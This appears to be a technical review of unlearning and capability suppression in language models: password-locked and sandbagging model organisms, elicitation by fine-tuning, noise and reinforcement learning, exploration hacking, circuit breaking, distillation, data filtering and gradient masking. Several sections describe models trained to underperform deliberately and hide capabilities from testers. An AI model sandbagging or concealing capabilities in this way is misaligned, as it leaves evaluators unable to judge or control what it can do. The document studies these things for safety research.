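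Users who know that a model invents things may stop believing it when it is right. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply to Eldan and Russinovich, reports that its author mistook the real novelist Jasper Fforde for a hallucination. As with the hidden weakening of Claude Fable 5, the doubt extends to answers that the change did not affect.

Claiming ignorance is safer than inventing an answer, but it can also mislead. "I couldn't find any information" suggests that the model looked and found nothing, when a developer had decided to suppress the answer. An open refusal would be clearer, but it could reveal that the person being asked about had requested the removal of their details.

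## Models trained to answer like a weaker model

After most unlearning experiments, nobody knows how much of the forbidden capability remains in the model. Researchers can measure hidden capability in a password-locked model, which they train to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Adding the password shows them how well the model can perform. They use these models to test elicitation methods, which are ways of getting a model to show its best performance.

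In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless given a password, and named the result Cedar. In one test, Cedar had to count the musical instruments among a couch, four chairs, five trombones and six other instruments. With the password, it correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar wrote an equally tidy list and answered 8. A user would probably take this for an ordinary mistake, as users of Claude Fable 5 might have done with its weakened answers before Anthropic made the weakening visible.

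### How the lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, started with strong models of about 7 billion weights and a weak one, usually Pythia-1B. They fine-tuned each strong model on two kinds of example:

D_lock = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Here x is a problem, such as a programming exercise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", which taught the model to respond only to the right one.

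The strong answers came from a version of the same model that the researchers had trained to do the task well. They also trained the weak model on some strong answers, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the problem.

The examples with the password keep the capability in the model, because if the model's strong answers got worse during training, the loss on those examples would rise and training would correct the decline. Unlearning has no such safeguard for the material in the forget set.

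### Unlocking with demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning the locked models on correct answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on problems not used for locking or unlocking.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Effect of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Nearly full recovery from a handful |
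| Mathematics | 12,500 | Nearly full recovery from a handful |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Fast recovery, but short of the level with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Most of the performance, after a few hundred |

On the first three tasks, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU needed many more, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer is only a single letter. On the third task, demonstrations using the reference explanations did not restore full performance, probably because the models could not imitate those explanations well. Demonstrations using the strong model's answers did.

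Training on four programs can hardly teach a model to program. The weak model is a rough control for this, because it was trained on strong answers to a tenth of the problems, about 380 in programming, and was still weak. But it was also much smaller, so it is not a proper substitute for a model that was never trained to have the capability.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations were answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their own performance with the password. Adding more of these answers did not help. A tester with only poor demonstrations could therefore underestimate what a patched model can still do.

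Demonstrations also work on larger models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent of the gap between their scores with and without the password. One correct answer to a task was enough to raise Cedar's score on that task above its score with the password.

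Training on a demonstration can raise a model's score by more than removing the lock would. Taylor and colleagues locked a second model, Oak, only on hacking exercises. The password raised its score by 13 percentage points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so most of that gain did not come from undoing the lock. Training on one demonstration also raised the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning test by 10 points. In a blind exercise, a team that could train all five models classified only two correctly as locked or unlocked, partly because it ran out of time.

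The most convincing results come from training that could not have taught the task. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) locked a model with 35 billion weights so that it would not report security flaws that a smaller model usually misses. They also gave the original model the same treatments. The figures show the percentage of these flaws that each model reported.

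| Treatment | Locked model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 71.2% |
| 64 training steps on unrelated conversations | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| 2 training steps on the smaller model's answers to similar problems | 61.4% | 23.5% |

The conversations contained nothing about security flaws, yet after training on them the locked model did as well as the original did after the same training. The smaller model found only 7.8 per cent of the flaws in the test, so its answers could have taught the locked model very little, and the capability must have been there already. Comparing the locked model's score of 31.4 per cent with that of the untreated original would have suggested that less than half of the capability had returned.

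### Whether unlocking one subject unlocks others

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single subject. For the mathematics problems, demonstrations from one branch unlocked the others as fully as demonstrations from every branch did. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on either one also unlocked the other. The effect varied more across the subjects in MMLU. Unlocking usually spread to other subjects even when each had its own password.

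Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 percentage points on the hacking exercises and by 41 at noughts and crosses. But Oak, which underperformed only on hacking, did not improve at it after training on reasoning or programming. A tester who restores a model's performance in one subject therefore can't assume that its performance in others has been restored too.

Le and colleagues found a likely reason why broad locks open all at once. They compared each model's internal states with and without the password and measured their positions along the direction that separated them. In one small model, this value was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As the researchers raised it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for over half of the way and then rose steeply. In models locked on two subjects, a direction measured on one also unlocked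 the other. The lock seems to control whether the model withholds its best answer, regardless of the subject.

### When reinforcement learning fails

A tester who can recognise a good answer but has none to train the model on can use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds. In each round, the locked model answered 640 problems, and they trained it on the best 64 answers.

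This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining errors, but only when the weak model was sometimes right. It worked badly in mathematics with models that imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solved a problem. It failed completely with a model trained to produce random text.

As a hypothetical example, if a locked model solves one problem in 20, a round of 640 yields about 32 correct answers to learn from. If it solves one in 1,000, more than half of the rounds yield none, and the training reinforces wrong answers.

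Reinforcement learning's failure to restore a capability is poor evidence that the capability is gone. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write code with hidden bugs in certain contexts, which cut the share of tests its code passed from about 65 to 20 per cent. The most strongly locked version stayed near that level throughout reinforcement learning because it rarely produced better code to reward. About 100 steps of training on good examples from a smaller model then restored its performance completely.

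### A harder lock

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared elicitation methods on ordinary password locks and on a harder kind that adds circuit breaking. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes circuit breaking as retraining that pushes a model's internal states away from their original values. RMU does something similar for hazardous subjects.

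According to Le and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could each recover hidden performance, but adding a steering vector could not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked. Finke and colleagues likewise say the harder lock resists prompting on programming tasks but does not resist fine-tuning.

Later work complicates both findings. Le and colleagues recovered 94 and 99 per cent of the gap in two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, by setting internal states to their unlocked values instead of adding a fixed amount to them. They also built their own version of the harder lock, on which even fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent. With the password, that model still scored within four percentage points of the original, but a tester without it could easily have concluded that the capability was gone.

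*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of lock from *The Elicitation Game* on Mistral models and got different results for fine-tuning. The figures show accuracy after each method on the version built from the base model.

| Method | Password lock | Lock with circuit breaking |
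|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning a LoRA add-on | 39.2% | 55.2% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 15.6% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning was much worse than five examples in the prompt at undoing the ordinary password lock, although Le and colleagues had found fine-tuning almost perfectly reliable on their own locks. The training settings may be responsible. Niyigaba and colleagues chose them using a separate set of MMLU questions, and unsuitable settings have made other patches look stronger than they were. If fine-tuning had been the only test, the password lock would have looked more destructive than the lock with circuit breaking.

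How researchers score an answer can also mislead them. Le and colleagues seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap on a released model with circuit breaking when they counted only the letter the model chose, but 35 per cent when they also required coherent text.

Finke and colleagues also trained a model to resist elicitation. In its private reasoning, the model still usually identified the hard flaws, but it reported at most 7.8 per cent of them in the standard tests. After 512 steps of training on unrelated conversations, eight times the standard amount, it reported 40 per cent.

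### Adding noise to the weights

All of these training methods need suitable examples or a way to score answers. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test that involves no training. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The researchers add a small random number to each weight:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

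Random noise should make an ordinary model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before the skill and so raise the score. Tice and colleagues tried about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers and calculated an improvement ratio, the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

| Model and task | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
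|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | Instruction to fail | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction to fail | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Note that a high score would prevent deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

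The ratio depends heavily on the starting score. A rise from 5 to 50 per cent gives a ratio of 10, while Mistral Large's rise from 66.6 to 100 per cent gives only about 1.5. The Mistral Large result also comes from just 30 problems.

Like compression, random noise contains no information about the subject. The researchers picked the best of about 500 noisy versions of the model, but that choice can supply only about nine bits of information, far too little to encode the answers to a long test. A large rise in the test score is therefore strong evidence that the capability was already in the weights.

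The absence of a rise is much weaker evidence, because noise has usually failed to unlock later password-locked models. It recovered 0 to 3 per cent of the gap in Le and colleagues' eleven models, and it raised the share of hard flaws reported by Finke and colleagues' locked model from 0.7 to only 3.3 per cent. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where their models were underperforming and 1.04 where they weren't, a difference too small and inconsistent to identify a locked model reliably.

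Adding noise has worked better, though not always, when a model underperforms only because it was instructed to. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, noise raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU from 27.3 to 56.5 per cent, about as much as fine-tuning a LoRA add-on did. But noise lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 47.3 to 45.9 per cent, while fine-tuning raised it to about 60.

### How far the results carry over to unlearning

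Developers train a password lock to preserve a capability, but they use gradient ascent or RMU to remove one. The ease of undoing a lock therefore doesn't show that unlearning is easy to undo. Entering the password shows that a locked model still has the capability. Because an unlearned model has no password, we would need other evidence that the capability survived before predicting that unlearning will fail as quickly as a lock.

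The patch would also need to suppress all the knowledge on its subject through something like a shared mechanism, so that training the model on some examples brings back the others. Deeb and Roger's results fit this pattern for facts from the models' original training, but not for the invented birthdays after two of the three unlearning methods. Some patches designed to destroy knowledge have therefore behaved as if they only masked it, but not all of them have.

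A locked model can relearn to write its best programs from a few examples, because each example demonstrates the general skill. But an example that demonstrates a fact also reveals the fact itself, so evidence from programming and mathematics is most relevant to patches that suppress skills, and weaker for patches that erase names or dates.

The locked models may also have been unusually easy to unlock, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into each model shortly before or during the locking. To test this, they built tiny models with 18 million weights that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The number was still small, but it is unknown whether the same ratio would hold for a large language model.

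Models trained to answer like a weaker model are more useful for checking the tests that researchers apply to unlearning. If a method can't recover the hidden capability from such a model, its failure on an unlearned copy of the same model, tested on the same subject, is not evidence that the capability was removed. If the method needs ten examples to recover the hidden capability but thousands for the unlearned copy, unlearning has done something that training the model to answer weakly did not. Researchers would still need to compare the unlearned copy with a model never trained on the subject to find out whether unlearning removed the capability or only masked it more strongly.

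## Training a model that never acquires the capability

A developer can release a model that never learned a forbidden subject instead of patching one that did. The developer might train a fresh model on the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning, filter the subject out of the training data, or confine knowledge of the subject to weights that can be deleted later. In experiments with small models, all three approaches have resisted retraining far better than most patches on finished models. Filtering has worked less well against a broad skill such as hacking, and a user can still supply missing facts in the prompt.

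### Why perfect imitation is not enough

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an ideal patch, which makes a model's outputs match those of a control never trained on the unwanted capability. They had such controls because they trained every model in these experiments themselves. In the language experiment, which aimed to remove Korean, a model with 100 million weights learned from a billion tokens each of English and Korean, while the control saw only the English. In the arithmetic experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, a model with 300 million weights learned all four operations alongside ordinary English text, while the control learned only addition and subtraction.

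They used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The loss measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are:

L = Σ P_teacher(y) × log[P_teacher(y) ÷ P_student(y)], for every possible next token y

If the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 50 per cent each and the student gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the loss is about 0.51. The loss is zero if their probabilities match exactly.

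In each experiment, the researchers trained two students with the control as the teacher. One student started as the full model, which already had the forbidden capability, and the other started with random weights. Both losses fell almost to zero, so the students' outputs nearly matched the control's. The researchers then trained all three models on the forbidden material for 500 steps. The student that started as the full model regained the capability quickly, while the other student took about as long as the control to learn it.

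The students had the same teacher and behaved almost identically, so the difference must have come from what survived in the full model's weights. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and recorded the best recovery at each point, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the slow recoveries.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Most developers don't have a model trained without the forbidden material that they could copy, so Lee and colleagues tried using unlearned models as teachers. They unlearned the material with gradient difference, RMU, and MaxEnt, which pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture.

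The student's training text still included Korean or multiplication, but the student learned from the teacher's predictions, and the unlearned teacher no longer predicted the right continuation of a Korean sentence. Even if the teacher's weights still held the capability, its outputs gave the student very little to learn it from.

Every distilled student recovered the forbidden capability more slowly than its teacher, and some recovered almost as slowly as the never-trained control. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, probably because it produced a poor teacher. The RMU teacher correctly answered 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems and 6.8 per cent of the forbidden ones, while the MaxEnt teacher correctly answered 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent.

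The best students nearly meet the standard for removal, but the test covers only the early part of relearning. Its 500 steps used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1 per cent of the amount used to teach the original model the language. The test does not show whether the student and the control would need the same amount of training to become fluent.

The main drawback is a second full training run, but the developer has much less text to label. Filtering requires a decision about every document in the training data, whereas Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of it to make the teacher. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and they could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

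### Randomising only part of the weights

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a variant called UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of from random weights:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ is the model's weights, N is random numbers of the kind used to start a new model, α is the fraction of the old weights to discard, and β scales the random numbers. If a weight is 0.5, the random number is 0.2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. When α and β are both 1, the random numbers replace the old weights entirely.

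The damaged copy then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on permitted material or has gone through the training data once. α had a much larger effect than β. Even β = 0, which shrinks every weight without adding noise, could work.

The researchers scored resistance to relearning on a scale where 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as good as the never-trained control:

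Resistance = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_control − P_unlearned)

Each P is a model's performance on the forbidden material after retraining. In an invented example, the unlearned model recovers to 80 per cent, the control reaches 20 and the UNDO model reaches 35. The UNDO model's resistance is then (35 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80), or 0.75.

More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of the never-trained control with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train that control from scratch. Lee and colleagues measured computing in training steps, which omits the work of running the teacher at each step, so the real saving is probably smaller.

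UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model that the researchers had not trained themselves. They tried to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge measured by WMDP, but the model could not recover from heavy damage. The table shows its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after the repair. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Share of the old weights discarded (α) | MMLU after repair |
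|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues had to settle for an α of 0.25. This slowed relearning in both subjects, but the trade-off between resistance and lost general knowledge was about the same as with rival methods. They attribute this to too little repair. At an α of 0.6, repairing the small models had taken about 35 per cent of their original training data for Korean and 20 per cent for arithmetic. Gemma had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers were able to use only 300 million to repair it, or 0.015 per cent. A large developer could use far more, but these experiments do not show whether that would be enough.

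### Filtering the documents before training

A model doesn't have to unlearn a subject that was left out of its training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more instructional and specialist text.

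Their filter has two stages. The first searched every training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology. About 91.6 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage sent the rest to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which tried to separate hazardous biology from harmless text that used the same words. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

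The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged. It removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage and 9.36 per cent from the final one. The weaker filter removed the same documents from the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

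O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no overall loss on 53 MMLU subjects outside the filtered area or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But these were modest models, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50 per cent on the public biology questions. Standard tests could also miss other effects of removing so many documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the biology test, because a model could score 46 per cent on the original questions by always choosing the longest option, without knowing any biology. They kept 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. For a harder test, they hid the options from the model and measured the probability it gave each possible answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered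 model, but circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states on the forbidden subject, lowered scores further.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers retrained each model for 10,000 steps on the hazardous biology papers. The retraining used about 305 million tokens and took around 17 hours on two high-end graphics chips. Afterward, the filtered models still had much less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in models trained on unfiltered data.

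These results are better evidence of how much it takes to teach the subject than of hidden knowledge. A filtered model is a never-trained control, apart from whatever the filter missed, so giving it the capability means teaching it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for little extra money, and the researchers expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. They used the same learning rate in all the reported runs. They say they tuned their attacks as well as they could, but a different kind of retraining might work better.

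O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the training data, hoping this would make the model harder to retrain than filtering alone would. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in another. The false papers seemed to slow relearning slightly, but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test questions.

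### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A looser filter would discard less harmless science but leave more hazardous text for the model to learn from.

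*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to train a model on all the data and remove unwanted knowledge later. The method controls which weights each example can change, so that knowledge of a chosen subject ends up in a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* refines this method into selective gradient masking (SGTM).

Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the weights for the forbidden subject. The software then treats each example according to its label:

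- Text labelled as forbidden passes through the whole network, but training changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as permitted passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

For forbidden text, the software calculates the direction of change for every weight and then sets it to zero outside the reserved part:

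∇θ = (∇θ_reserved, 0)

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Suppose a network has only two weights, 0.8 and 0.3, and the developer has reserved the second. A biology article that would otherwise have raised them by 0.1 and 0.2 raises only the second, to 0.5. The developer later sets that weight to zero, which removes what the article taught.

The method can also work when some of the forbidden text is unlabelled. Once the reserved weights start to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. The researchers tested this by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from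 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The share that leaked into the other weights was smaller in larger models, though even the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter discarded only biology articles, and the strict one also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

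| Method | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up about 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or 3.7 per cent. The SGTM model therefore needed about two-thirds of that amount of biology text, and the RMU model less than a tenth. SGTM's result was closer to the weak filter's when compared against controls matched for general knowledge.

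SGTM needed 5 or 6 per cent more computing than ordinary training to reach the same level of general knowledge. One training run also produces two models, one with knowledge of the forbidden subject and one without. A developer could give the full version to vetted researchers and release the other to everyone. Stealing the public version's weights would not give someone the full capability, unlike stealing Claude Fable 5's weights.

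The evidence comes from small models and harmless topics. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, because models this small are too weak for a meaningful test of dangerous capabilities.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used data removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights. Moonshot was preparing to let anyone download them. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

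The company measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. These are the results in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

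Comparing the released model with the version without the cuts shows what the missing data would have added. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model kept about 83 per cent of the full version's improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points). The cuts did meet Moonshot's narrower aim, since the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test and the released one does not.

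The new model had already seen some of the forbidden material. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts could not remove anything that K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot's figures also don't show how much retraining would restore the lost ability. Anyone with the weights could train the model on hacking tasks, and they would need to close a gap of only 9.5 points.

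Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of learning from a teacher that withholds a subject. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a different hacking test, when NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable, whose safeguards stopped it from answering many cybersecurity requests. A student trained on those outputs would have been exposed to little of Fable's hacking ability, much as Lee and colleagues' students were exposed to little Korean. But this explanation depends on an unproven accusation, and K3 may have been weaker at hacking for other reasons, such as less training on difficult code.

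### Why a broad skill can survive

O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why filtering works better in some areas than in others. A model can learn a precise scientific fact, such as which mutation a laboratory observed in a particular virus, only from the few documents that contain it. The researchers contrast such facts with tendencies, such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests, which do not require precise knowledge. They also tested another team's models and found that those trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain than those trained on unfiltered data.

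Hacking is a skill rather than a tendency, but it draws on far more than documents about hacking. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, predicting how it will behave, running tools and learning from failed attempts, all of which ordinary programming teaches. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 65.7 per cent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Much of the hacking ability that remained therefore likely came from the general coding that Moonshot kept.

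Not every skill survives in this way. Lee and colleagues' control model never learned multiplication, even though it could add. Whether a skill survives probably depends on whether the model can build it from what it still knows, and a model with 3 trillion weights can build much more than one with 300 million. Removing all the documents about a skill may therefore become less effective as models improve, even if the filter makes no mistakes. To remove the rest of the hacking skill, Moonshot might have had to give up some of the coding ability its customers wanted.

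### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a developer cannot control what a model does by removing knowledge alone. Language models can learn a new task or idea from the text in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A user can therefore put back what the developer took out. If M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one and x is a forbidden question, then:

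M(x) ≈ M̂(explanation + x)

In their example, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still knows what a cat is, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. If a user explains that some cats are big and striped, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model could no longer recognise zebras.

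The argument applies even to a model that was never trained on the material. By the usual definition, a model that has never encountered tigers has unlearned them perfectly, yet it can still do what the developer wanted to prevent. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, though they doubt that filters can catch everything, because a harmless-looking question may be dangerous only in context. They add that an open refusal can help a malicious user by confirming that a particular chemical recipe is dangerous. A weak answer from a model that lacks the knowledge would not confirm this.

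*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* tested part of the argument a year later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights without affecting the models' ability to use them when the prompt supplied them.

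Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from answering even when the abstract they were given contained the answer, but retraining quickly undid it in models that had trained on unfiltered data. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted either attack used alone. None of the defences held when the researchers retrained a model and also gave it the abstracts. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts that models trained with SGTM will have the same weakness to supplied information, but does not test this.

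These results confirm the simpler half of Shumailov and colleagues' argument. The models only had to find an answer in a short text, not derive a forbidden idea from a definition and their general knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is indirect evidence for the harder half, because it solved most hacking tasks after Moonshot had removed the hacking data from its later training. However, the missing material was not supplied in the prompt, and the model may have kept some of it from Kimi K3.

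The weakness matters less if the missing material is hard to find. A user has to obtain the right document before putting it in a prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already search for it may gain little from the model. The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could leave hazardous biology out of the model and have the model consult a separate database only for vetted scientists.
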